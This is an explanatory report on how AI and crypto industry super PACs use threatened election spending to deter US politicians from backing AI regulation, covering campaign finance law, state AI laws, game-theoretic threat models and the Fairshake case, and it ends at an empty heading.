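# Industry super PACs as a deterrent to candidates who campaign on AI regulation

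## Super PACs, the dispute over AI rules, and what deterrence means

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In 2025 and 2026, investors and executives in the American AI industry funded several such committees and promised to spend against politicians who want stricter rules for AI developers. The best known is Leading the Future, whose main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The approach came from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Donors who favour regulation set up a rival group, Public First, with money from the AI company Anthropic.

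Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter campaign finance law, estimates in its critical study *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry gave more than $180 million to super PACs and allied non-profits before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes Anthropic's donations, so it overstates what donors gave to oppose regulation.

### How unlimited spending became lawful

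American law treats a gift to a candidate differently from an independent expenditure, which is money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any candidate or party. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on gifts, because a gift can buy a promise, but struck down limits on independent expenditures. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains the Court's reasoning that an ad the candidate had no hand in is worth less to the candidate, and so is a poor way to pay for a favour. Companies and unions, however, could not use their general funds to call for a candidate's election or defeat, or to run broadcast ads that named a candidate shortly before a vote.

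Citizens United, a small non-profit corporation, ran into that ban in 2008, when it wanted to pay cable companies to offer its film about Hillary Clinton for free during the presidential primaries. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in January 2010. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, the Court held that independent expenditures, including those by corporations, do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of it. The Court kept the disclosure rules and left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place.

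*SpeechNow.org v. FEC* followed two months later. A group of individuals wanted to pool their money for independent ads, but federal law capped each person's contribution at $5,000 a year. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently. It struck down the caps for such groups but, as the FEC records, upheld the requirement that they register and report. SpeechNow had planned to take money only from individuals. The modern super PAC took shape when the FEC later confirmed that companies, unions and other committees may also give to such groups without limit.

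Both rulings assume that the danger is a bargain between donor and candidate. But an industry can announce that it will spend against anyone who backs a certain kind of bill without striking a bargain with the politicians it hopes to influence, or even speaking to them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court repeated that Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent an exchange of money for official action, or the appearance of one, and a public threat to buy attack ads is neither.

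### Campaigns, parties, super PACs and non-profits

Super PACs work alongside three other kinds of organisation, and the differences between them decide who can answer an attack and how fast.

| | Money in | Money out | Are donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | Capped gifts, none from company or union treasuries | The candidate's own race | Yes |
| Party committee | Capped gifts | Its candidates, with or without their involvement | Yes |
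| Super PAC | Unlimited gifts from people, companies, unions and other committees | Unlimited independent expenditures, nothing to candidates or parties | Yes, though a donor may be a group that keeps its own donors private |
| 501(c)(4) group | Unlimited gifts | Some political work beside its other activities | Usually not |

Contribution caps are low. Ballotpedia's *PACs and Super PACs* lists limits of $3,500 to a candidate per election and $44,300 a year to a national party committee for one common kind of ordinary PAC. Someone with $10 million to spend on a single House race therefore has to buy ads directly or give to a super PAC or a non-profit. Donors often combine these vehicles in a network, which consists of a lead super PAC and its affiliates, usually one for each party and a 501(c)(4) group.

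A super PAC is free of caps only if it acts independently of candidates. If it makes an ad in consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's suggestion, the law counts the ad as a contribution to that candidate, and the ordinary limits apply. Until 2026 parties also faced a limit on what they could spend in coordination with their candidates. FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the Court removed this limit on 30 June, in a case brought by the Republican Senate campaign committee. A party can now spend without limit on ads that it plans with a candidate under attack. But parties must still raise the money in capped contributions, as Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes. And because the old limits governed spending on general elections,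 the ruling does little for a candidate who is attacked in a primary.

### What the public can see, and when

The FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 3X* sets two deadlines for super PACs to report their spending quickly. Up to the 20th day before an election, a committee has 48 hours to file once its independent expenditures on that election reach $10,000. After that day, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. The time to file runs from when the ad reaches the public, regardless of when the committee pays for it. Committees must add together what they spend supporting a candidate and opposing that candidate's opponent, so spending $6,000 to support one House candidate and $5,000 to oppose the opponent reaches the $10,000 threshold. In each filing, the committee must certify under penalty of perjury that the spending was independent.

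Donors' names come out more slowly, in the committee's periodic reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money does not necessarily appear. If a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the report names the group but not the group's own donors. Critics call this "dark money".

The filings have a worse gap for anyone studying deterrence, because they record money only after a committee has spent it. When a threat frightens a politician into silence, whoever made it has no further spending to report.

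The FEC also could not enforce campaign finance law throughout the 2026 campaign. It needs four commissioners to act, and it fell below that number on 1 May 2025. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* reported a year later that the agency still could not open investigations, issue fines or write rules. The law stayed in force, and the Congressional Research Service explains that a restored commission can pursue earlier violations and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate on a party-line vote on 1 December 2026.

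### Why primaries are the cheaper target

Most seats in Congress are safe for one party. Their incumbents have little to fear in the general election, so a super PAC that wants to deter them has to threaten them with losing the primary. Primaries are also cheaper to influence, mainly because fewer people vote in them. If 60,000 people vote in a district's primary and 300,000 in its general election, switching one voter in a hundred means persuading 600 people in the primary but 3,000 in the general election, and the campaign has to reach five times as many people to do it. Party labels also make general election voters harder to persuade. A loyal Democrat will usually vote Democratic whatever the ads claim, but in a Democratic primary every candidate has the same label, and voters know little about many of them.

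For example, Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-sponsored New York's AI safety law, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The primary would very likely decide who took the seat. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* reported that groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $15 million for and against Bores. It also judged that the ads had mostly made him better known, so groups that can reach a small electorate at low cost will not necessarily persuade it.

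### The dispute over state AI laws

The dispute centres on two state laws passed in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both apply to developers of frontier models, the largest and most advanced AI models. Levy (2026) writes in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that the laws require these companies to create protocols against catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack. The RAISE Act also requires companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In 2026 Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a similar bill that also requires an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its own policies.

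The industry's political groups want one national standard in place of such laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), their core argument is that 50 different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. The complaint about overlap has some merit. A company trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rule about how it develops that model in practice affects customers in every other state. This supports having a single rule but doesn't settle how strict that rule should be.

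Supporters of the state laws fear that a single federal rule would be weak, or would never come. When two House members published a draft federal law in June 2026, a safety group objected that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Federal law often sets a minimum and lets states go further. Pre-emption, where a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, can prevent states from exceeding that minimum. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has said that Washington is not acting.

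The Senate had already stripped out a provision to pre-empt state AI laws, as Stan notes, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. No court had settled the question by the end of November. Colorado, which faced suits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice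 Department, replaced its act with a weaker one before any judge ruled.

Congress has come closer to a compromise than the campaign ads suggest. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes a draft published in June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Their next attempt, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require large developers to publish risk frameworks, submit to independent audits and report incidents, much as California, New York and Illinois chose to do. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. States could not add new duties in those areas, but they could still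 regulate companies that only use AI and protect children. The dispute is now more about whether a state may require more than Congress does than about whether developers should disclose their risks.

No bill has settled the dispute. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change in control but thinks the change could bring a federal standard. As of early December 2026, the state laws stand and the terms of any federal override are undecided, so both sets of donors have a reason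 to care what members of the new Congress are willing to say.

### Deterrence and what would have to be true

Deterrence happens when a politician drops or avoids a position because of expected spending against those who hold it, whether or not anyone spends anything. A retreat from AI regulation is therefore evidence of deterrence only if fear of the spending contributed to it, which is hard to establish. In Utah, a bill modelled on the California and New York laws stalled in 2026 after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed". In Florida, the speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, cited Trump's wishes when the chamber declined to advance an AI bill that DeSantis wanted. Levy reports both cases, and in both the pressure on record came from the president. But Leading the Future also funded a PAC supporting a candidate for governor in Florida,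 and an outsider cannot easily separate its influence there from Trump's.

Donors can also use money to defeat a particular candidate. That removes one vote and, as a separate effect, may deter other candidates. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that a single junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. On this view, the winning side turns its victories into "a threat towards other candidates".

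Donors can also use super PACs for selection, which means helping people who already agree with them win office. The Campaign Legal Center describes the industry's aim in 2026 as electing "a critical mass of sympathetic legislators", which donors can do without frightening anyone. Another aim is access to lawmakers. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to the reform group Issue One, and such lobbying gives companies access to members as they write bills. Michael Beckel of Issue One argues that campaign spending likewise shapes "who is at the table".

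A network's win rate, the share of its races in which its side won, is therefore a poor measure of deterrence. A network that supports safe incumbents will win nearly every race but may deter no one. Another might lose its most expensive race and still leave many other politicians unwilling to face the same opposition.

For threats to keep politicians away from AI regulation in a lasting way, five things have to hold:

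1. The group can pay. It needs enough money to attack in many places at once, or at least to leave each politician unsure who comes next.
2. It will carry out the threat. A credible threat is one that its targets expect the group to act on if they ignore it, even where the attack is expensive or the group has little to gain from that one seat.
3. Attacks cost votes. The ads have to hurt the candidate they name, in the kind of race where the group would run them.
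4. Politicians believe that they do. Candidates, their advisers and party leaders have to expect the damage and to connect it with their position on AI.
5. Nothing offsets the loss. Counter-spending by donors who favour regulation could do so, and so could party support, free publicity or voters who like a candidate better for having the industry as an enemy.

The third condition can hold without the fourth, and the fourth without the third. Politicians act on what they believe about ads, so ads that change no votes will still deter someone who thinks they do, and effective ads will not deter someone who thinks they don't work. Politicians can correct such mistakes by watching elections, but only slowly and unreliably, since a candidate who loses after many attack ads might have lost anyway. On the fifth condition, an offset has to make up for the burden of being attacked as well as the lost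 votes. A legislator who is sure of surviving an attack may still prefer to avoid a year of fundraising and hostile television if they don't care much about AI.

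## What formal models say about threats to spend

A politician who is thinking of campaigning for AI regulation can compare what the position is worth with what an attack might cost. The politician stays silent if

q × d × V > R

Here q is the chance that a network attacks someone who takes the position, d is how much an attack lowers that person's probability of winning, V is what the seat is worth to them, and R, measured in the same units as V, is what they gain from taking the position, whether in votes, donations or the satisfaction of acting on a conviction. Economists and political scientists have built several models of such threats, which differ mainly in which of the four terms they are meant to explain.

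### Forty legislators and money for ten attacks

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 legislators want to back a bill, that a network opposed to it can afford ten attacks, and that V is 100, R is 5 and d is 0.15. A legislator who backs the bill alone is certain to be attacked, so the expected loss is 1 × 0.15 × 100 = 15. This is three times the gain of 5, so the legislator stays silent. If all 40 back the bill, the network can attack only one in four. Each then expects to lose 0.25 × 0.15 × 100 = 3.75, which is less than the gain, so nobody has a reason to drop out.

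| Legislators who back the bill | Chance of attack for each | Expected loss if d = 0.15 | Expected loss if d = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 100% | 15 | 4 |
| 20 | 50% | 7.5 | 2 |
| 30 | 33% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 25% | 3.75 | 1 |

The break-even point is 30 backers. Each backer does better to stay if there are more than that and to leave if there are fewer. Universal support and universal silence are therefore both stable, even with the same legislators, bill and network funds. Which outcome occurs depends on what each legislator expects the others to do. This coordination problem lets a network deter many more politicians than it could afford to fight.

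The network can make coordination harder still by announcing whom it will attack first. Suppose it publishes a ranking of the 40 legislators and commits to attacking the ten highest-ranked backers. The top ten know they will be attacked if they speak up, so they stay silent whatever the others do. The next ten can work this out and see that they would then be the highest-ranked backers, so they stay silent too. The same reasoning applies to the remaining 20. A threat against a bill's chief sponsors, or against whoever speaks up first, works roughly this way.

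Counter-spending lowers d. If donors who favour the bill answer every attack with ads of their own, and an attack then lowers a legislator's probability of winning by only 0.04, even a lone backer expects to lose only 4 and goes ahead, whatever colleagues do. This requires donors to push d below R/V, which is 0.05 here. If they can afford to answer only five attacks, up to five legislators can back the bill safely, but a sixth would expect to lose more than 5. For a broad coalition, answering five attacks lowers the break-even point from 30 backers to 19.

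However, if the strain of being attacked adds 2 to a legislator's loss on the same scale, the lone backer's expected loss rises from 4 to 6, and staying silent is again the better choice.

### Threats that cost nothing when they work

In the example, the network spends nothing if all 40 legislators stay silent. Chamon and Kaplan (2013) modeled this possibility in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* to explain why American industries give so little to campaigns compared with what they gain from government. The sugar industry gave $2.8 million in the 1997–98 election cycle, while federal sugar policy brought it a net gain of over $1 billion in 1998 alone.

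Chamon and Kaplan's model has two candidates, A and B, and one special interest group, which cares about a single policy and not about who wins. Voters dislike the policy, but campaign money sways some of their votes. The group first tells each candidate how much it will give. The candidates then simultaneously decide how far to support the group's policy. In earlier models, what a candidate received depended only on that candidate's own position. Chamon and Kaplan let it depend on both positions, so the group can also tell A that it will give the money to B if A refuses.

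In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a candidate accepts any offer from an interest group that leaves them at least as likely to win as refusing would. If the candidate refuses, the group gives the opponent the largest sum it can, M. Since the candidate accepts, the group never has to carry out this threat, so it loses nothing by threatening the maximum. In a simple version that Chamon and Kaplan solve exactly, both candidates in a close race support the group's policy up to the point where it loses them as many votes as M would buy, and neither receives any money. When one candidate is well ahead, the group pays that candidate M while threatening to give M to the opponent instead, and gets twice as much support in return.

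In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give $10,000 to the opponent if the stronger candidate withholds support. Without threats, the group would have to pay $12,000 to get as much from the stronger candidate and $8,000 to get as much from the weaker one. Public records would show a gift of $2,000, but the group has obtained support worth $20,000.

To see whether threats could explain the sugar industry's success, Chamon and Kaplan looked at its 17 PACs, which held $800,000 in reserve. If the PACs threatened to spend the full reserve against the stronger candidate in each of the 435 House races, the threats would total $348 million. Allowing for the legal cap on PAC gifts reduces the threat to $110,000 a race, or $48 million in all, which is still 40 times what the PACs gave to House candidates. But $800,000 would cover a $110,000 threat in at most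 seven races. Multiplying by 435 makes sense only if hardly any candidates defy the threat, so the estimate assumes the failure to coordinate that kept the 40 legislators silent.

The cap does not apply to independent expenditures. Chamon and Kaplan conclude that the 2010 court rulings that freed such spending increased the influence of interest groups, but that spending could rise or fall, because a large group might now get what it wants through threats alone.

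Their evidence comes from PAC gifts to House candidates between 1984 and 1990. PACs that supported both parties almost never supported both candidates in the same race. Even in the closest races, only 7.4% of their money was in gifts that cancelled each other out, whereas standard models predict 100%. They also gave an average of about $182,000 (in 2010 dollars) to each winner of a lopsided race and about $133,000 to each candidate in a close one. Both patterns fit the model. But a group that only wanted a hearing from the next member of Congress might also back safe winners, and the data contain no record of threats.

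Chamon and Kaplan's closest example of punishment is the tobacco industry, whose PACs cut the share of their money going to Democrats from 49% in 1990 to 21% in 1998, after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits against the industry. Their model has only one interest group and no primaries, so it doesn't cover counter-spending or the races where attacks are cheapest.

A simpler explanation for the small sums is that donors gain little leverage, because a single contribution is only loosely connected to who wins and how legislators decide. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, describes this view. Both explanations would predict low spending, so we cannot tell which is right from the amount of money in a campaign.

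In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) study threats without payments. In their model, a policymaker who wants re-election always chooses the good policy if nobody interferes, but does so only in some circumstances if a pressure group can harass them. Honest and able leaders may then adopt bad policies, and needed reforms may come late. The condition q × d × V > R has a similar implication. A threat of a given size deters politicians from taking positions they value little, but not the positions they value most. A legislator for whom AI is one interest among twenty will give way to a much smaller threat than one who built a career on it.

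Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest that the public make pressure more expensive and office more rewarding, so that good policies become more likely. Making office more rewarding suits harassment that a politician can endure while keeping the seat. It may not work against election spending, which threatens the seat itself, because politicians have more to lose when the seat is more valuable.

Threats can also change who runs for office. *Plata o Plomo?* ("Silver or Lead?"), by Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), models groups that combine bribes with punishment. In the model, punishment makes public office less rewarding and so discourages able people from seeking it. The equivalent in AI politics would be a supporter of regulation who never runs, so observers would have no change of position to detect.

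### Why a network might fight at a loss

Chamon and Kaplan assume that a group can commit to its offers in advance, which makes every threat credible. In practice, once a politician has defied the group, an attack would use money the group could spend elsewhere, and the seat may not be worth it. A politician who knows this has little reason to fear the threat.

The economist Reinhard Selten described the same difficulty in a story about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of its towns. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, set out the payoffs, which look like this with a network in place of the store and politicians in place of the competitors:

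| | Politician gets | Network gets |
|---|---|---|
| Politician stays silent | 0 | a (more than 1) |
| Politician speaks out, network lets it pass | b (between 0 and 1) | 0 |
| Politician speaks out, network attacks | b − 1 | −1 |

Suppose the network meets 20 politicians one after another, and each can see what happened to those before. Selten argued that if everyone is rational and knows everyone else's payoffs, the network never attacks and deters nobody, even though attacking the first few to frighten the rest looks sensible. He reasoned backward from the end. After the 20th politician there is nobody left to frighten, so the network would save its money, and the 20th, knowing this, speaks out. Attacking the 19th therefore cannot influence the 20th, so the network lets the 19th speak out too, and the same argument applies back to the first. Selten called this a paradox because he did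 not expect sensible, well-informed people to behave as the argument predicts.

Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by adding a small amount of doubt. The politicians think there is some chance, *p*, that the network is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than not, perhaps because its donors are angry or ideological. A "weak" network, for which every attack is a loss, then has a reason to imitate a strong one. If it fails to attack even one politician who speaks out, everyone learns that it is weak, and all later politicians speak out. By attacking, it loses 1 today but protects a gain of *a* in each later round. While many rounds remain, even a weak network would attack, and since politicians foresee this, none of them speaks out.

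With n rounds left, a politician stays silent if p is greater than bⁿ. Take b = 1/2 and p = 1/10. With four rounds left the threshold is 1/16, which p exceeds, so the politician stays silent. With three rounds left the threshold is 1/8, and the politician speaks out. A weak network then attacks with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of an attack is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. The politician's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, slightly better than silence. If the network attacks, the remaining politicians raise their estimate that it is strong from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Kreps and Wilson note that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a strong opponent keeps challengers away as long as more than ten rounds remain.

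Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently reached much the same conclusion. In their model, a price war can succeed without driving a competitor out, as long as it leaves the competitor worse off than if it had stayed away. A super PAC network can likewise gain from a race that it loses. Milgrom and Roberts also allow for competitors that enter even when they are certain of a price war, because the market is worth it to them. Similarly, some politicians will hold their position against any threat, and a network that attacks them is spending to deter others who are watching.

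In the chain-store model of competing firms, everyone knows how much an attack hurts, but nobody can be sure how voters will respond to an ad campaign. When a network tries to deter other politicians by attacking a prominent candidate, as Leading the Future did with Alex Bores, those politicians learn both how likely the network is to attack (q) and how much damage its attacks do (d). They may conclude that the network will attack but that its attacks do little damage. Reputation models explain how a costly attack can raise q, but they give no reason to think that it raises d.

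Kreps and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which backing down once ruins a reputation, and that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is. A network that promises to oppose every supporter of a particular bill and then spares one without explanation risks more damage to its reputation than a network that made a vague promise.

Donors who spend against the industry have reputations of their own. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, two opponents meet repeatedly, each unsure how determined the other is. Neither wants to give way first, so both may keep taking losses for many rounds, which Kreps and Wilson compare to a game of chicken. A weak side eventually gives in. Such a long fight happens only if both sides have a long-term stake. A politician with one primary to get through has little reason to hold out to build a reputation, but a donor group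 that supports dozens of candidates has a strong one. When such a group enters, spending on both sides can rise sharply. Heavy industry spending may then mean that the industry's threats no longer work by themselves, even if it wins most of its races.

### The search for deterrence in war chests

Political scientists have looked for a related effect in war chests, the money that incumbents build up before a race. *Money Talks* (Epstein and Zemsky, 1995) models incumbents who raise funds to signal their strength and so keep good challengers away. In a similar model by Dharmapala (2002), a war chest deters challengers only because it reveals how effective the incumbent is. A year before the 2026 midterms, *How the money chase governs our elections* (Grossmann, 2025) reported that quarterly fundraising figures were already causing some candidates to drop out, and attributed most of the money's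 value to signalling.

Tests of whether incumbents' war chests deter challengers have produced mixed results. *Dynamic Analysis of the Role of War Chests in Campaign Strategy* (Box-Steffensmeier, 2002) tracked incumbents' funds over time in 397 House races in which an incumbent sought re-election in 1990, and found that war chests deterred high-quality challengers. *Campaign war chests and challenger emergence in state legislative elections* (Hogan, 2001) found a similar effect in eight states, strongest in the least professional legislatures. But *Campaign War Chests in Congressional Elections* (Ansolabehere and Snyder, 2000) found little evidence of deterrence in House elections from 1978 to 1998.

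Jay Goodliffe, a political scientist, also found that war chests had no deterrent effect in House elections. *The Effect of War Chests on Challenger Entry in U.S. House Elections* (2001), a summary by IFS, a group that opposes limits on campaign money, gives his explanation that incumbents raise funds to prepare for a strong challenger, not to prevent one. Goodliffe (2007) counts at least five studies of House races that found a deterrent effect and four that did not.

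Goodliffe's later paper, *When Do War Chests Deter?* (2005), suggests why the results conflict. In its model, the strongest incumbents deter good challengers without saving any money, and among the incumbents who succeed in deterring challengers, the weakest need the most. Alfonse D'Amato won a New York Senate seat in 1980 with 45% of the vote, narrowly ahead of Elizabeth Holtzman, and looked vulnerable in 1986. He raised more than $4 million early, and Holtzman decided not to run again, "in large part" because of that money, according to an aide. Safe senators could have less money than D'Amato and still face no serious opponent, so a researcher who only compared large war chests with small ones might conclude that war chests deter nobody.

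Epstein and Zemsky similarly conclude from their own model that deterrence would be visible in the data only in very limited circumstances, so earlier tests had understated it. Goodliffe (2009) goes further and calls the existing tests "uninformative", because incumbents who also save money for ordinary reasons can produce the patterns that other researchers took as evidence against deterrence. These arguments explain how deterrence could exist despite the negative findings, but they are not evidence that it does.

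Studies of AI super PACs face the same problem. A network has most reason to threaten the politicians who are most tempted to defy it. A study might therefore find that the most heavily threatened politicians are also the most outspoken, even if the threat had silenced many of their colleagues.

A challenger can avoid an incumbent's war chest only by giving up the race, whereas a politician can avoid a super PAC's opposition by dropping one position and still run. Because the politician gives up much less, threats over a single issue should deter more easily than war chests do.

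### How the same threat works on parties

*Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2004), an earlier draft of the iceberg model, describes the two candidates in a close race as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up supporting the group and neither receives its money. The same logic applies to parties. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a party gains 2 points of the national vote if it alone backs AI regulation, and 3 points if it receives the network's money. The network will give the money to a party that drops its support for regulation while its rival still backs it.

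If both parties back regulation, neither has an advantage and the network spends nothing. Either party can then gain a point on its rival by dropping regulation, because it loses 2 points but gains 3 from the network's spending. If both have dropped regulation, a party that takes it up again gains 2 points, but its rival gains 3. Each party therefore does better to drop regulation whatever the other does. When both drop it, neither has an advantage, just as if both had kept it, and the network has spent nothing.

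The result depends on the money being worth more votes than the issue. A party will not give up a policy that decides many people's votes, so the threat works best on policies that voters like but seldom vote on. The threat also requires an offer that is open to both parties. If the industry's money went to Republicans whatever Democrats did, Democrats would gain nothing by abandoning regulation. This gives a network a reason to have an affiliate for each party even if it prefers one of them. Donors who favour regulation can undo the threat with a smaller offer. In this example, they need to promise slightly more than 1 point's worth of money to any party that keeps regulation after its rival has dropped it.

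Parties can also shield their members, and Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest that their results help explain why political parties exist. In the example of the 40 legislators, a lone backer of the bill faces an expected loss of 15, but a party leader who gets everyone to back it together reduces each member's expected loss to 3.75. But if the party's majority depends on a few close seats, a network that aims all ten attacks at those seats threatens every member's committee posts and influence. The leader may then ask the whole party to keep quiet, including members whom the network would never have attacked.

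### Assumptions that may not hold

The condition q × d × V > R assumes that an attack results from taking the position, but a politician should consider how much the position adds to the risk of an attack. Suppose a network attacks half of the candidates who support AI regulation, but also 30% of those who do not, perhaps because it is helping an ally in the same race. With the earlier values of d and V, dropping the position reduces the expected loss by only (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.15 × 100 = 3, so a politician for whom R is 5 would keep the position. A network therefore weakens its threat on AI when it also picks targets for other reasons. But vagueness can help the network, because politicians who cannot tell which bills will provoke an attack may avoid the whole subject.

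The threat also depends on donors continuing to spend. In the reputation models, a weak player fights early because it expects many more rounds, and Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the longer the horizon and the more the firm cares about the future. Super PACs depend on a few people and companies who may lose interest, run into financial trouble, or get the federal law they wanted. Politicians who expect the money to be gone in two years have less to fear, and a network that expects the same has less reason to fight a losing race to build a reputation for the next one.

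The models also leave out targets who benefit from an attack. In the chain-store story, the competitor always loses 1 when attacked. A candidate, however, may gain money, publicity or votes from hostile ads. These gains reduce d, and if they outweigh the damage, d becomes negative. A little-known candidate would then have a reason to provoke the network.

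## Fairshake, the crypto industry's precedent, in 2024 and 2026

The closest real case to these models is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which has now been active in two national elections. Its chief backers are Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*). Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, has given the most. Ripple is a crypto payments company, and Andreessen Horowitz later helped fund Leading the Future. The network has two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans, and Protect Progress, which backs Democrats (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

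The crypto industry wanted Congress to write rules for it because the existing ones depended on who was president. Under Joe Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of US financial markets, pursued crypto companies aggressively, and under Trump it stopped. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the industry's method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving to allies or possible allies in both parties. The AI super PACs copied this method with help from two of the strategists behind it, Josh Vlasto and Chris Lehane.

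Fairshake raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections and spent more than $130 million of it on congressional races. As of August 2024, crypto companies had made nearly half of all corporate donations in that year's elections, according to The Intercept (2024).

### Porter and Brown in 2024

Fairshake made its first large attack in California's March 2024 Senate primary, spending roughly $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic House member and ally of Elizabeth Warren, the Senate's best-known critic of crypto. California puts candidates of all parties on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election. Porter came third and left Congress at the end of the year. The opinion piece *Democrats Are Greenlighting Trump's Crypto Corruption* (Lehmann, 2025) notes that crypto donors bragged about their decisive role in her defeat.

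The result makes it hard to believe that the ads kept Porter out of the top two. She won about 15% of the vote, while the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey won almost 32% each, so the ads would have had to take away more than half of her support. She already trailed Schiff in the polls before the ads began, and Schiff was paying for ads that raised Garvey's standing among Republicans. But a network that wants to be feared can gain from attacking someone who is likely to lose anyway, because other politicians will remember the $10 million better than the polls.

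Sherrod Brown of Ohio was a more important target. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee, through which most crypto bills have to pass, and had warned about crypto's risks, especially after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. In the spring of 2024 Coinbase's head of US policy denied that Brown and another sceptical Democrat, Jon Tester of Montana, were targets, but said there was "an opportunity" (Schwartz 2024). In August the network announced $12 million for Brown's Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Fortune (2024) reported that the technology investor Ron Conway, who had supported Fairshake, cut ties with it over this decision. By election day the network had spent about $40 million on the race.

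Brown lost by a little under four points, while Trump carried Ohio by about 11 on the same day, so Brown did far better than his party's presidential candidate. Brown would have won if two in every hundred voters had switched to him from Moreno, and $40 million of advertising could conceivably have moved that many. Ohio's Republican lean could also have produced the result without any crypto money, and one race is not enough to determine which happened.

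The network's ads in the two races did not mention cryptocurrency. The likely reason is that few people vote on a candidate's crypto policy, as the consumer group Public Citizen, which opposes the industry, has observed. An industry trying to defeat a candidate does better to advertise on whatever subject hurts that candidate most. The ads therefore gave voters no occasion to express an opinion about crypto, although the industry later claimed that they had expressed one. Vlasto, speaking for Fairshake, told The Land, a Cleveland news site, that voters had sent "a clear message" that Brown's agenda was out of touch with Ohio. Right after the election, Fairshake had credited its own efforts.

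Its donors and allies made sure other politicians noticed. The day after the election, Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, wrote that Washington had learned that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Axios' *Sherrod Brown challenges crypto PACs to rematch in Senate bid* (2025) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican who took over the Banking Committee, told a crypto conference in 2025, "Thank you to all y'all for getting rid of Sherrod Brown".

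Fairshake also spent about $10 million on each of two Democrats running for open Senate seats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. Slotkin spoke in favour of crypto during the campaign and won by fewer than 20,000 votes, according to IBJ's *Democrats drawing closer to crypto industry despite Trump divisions*. These two races showed Democrats that they too could earn the network's money, which is a condition of the model of threats against parties.

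### The GENIUS Act

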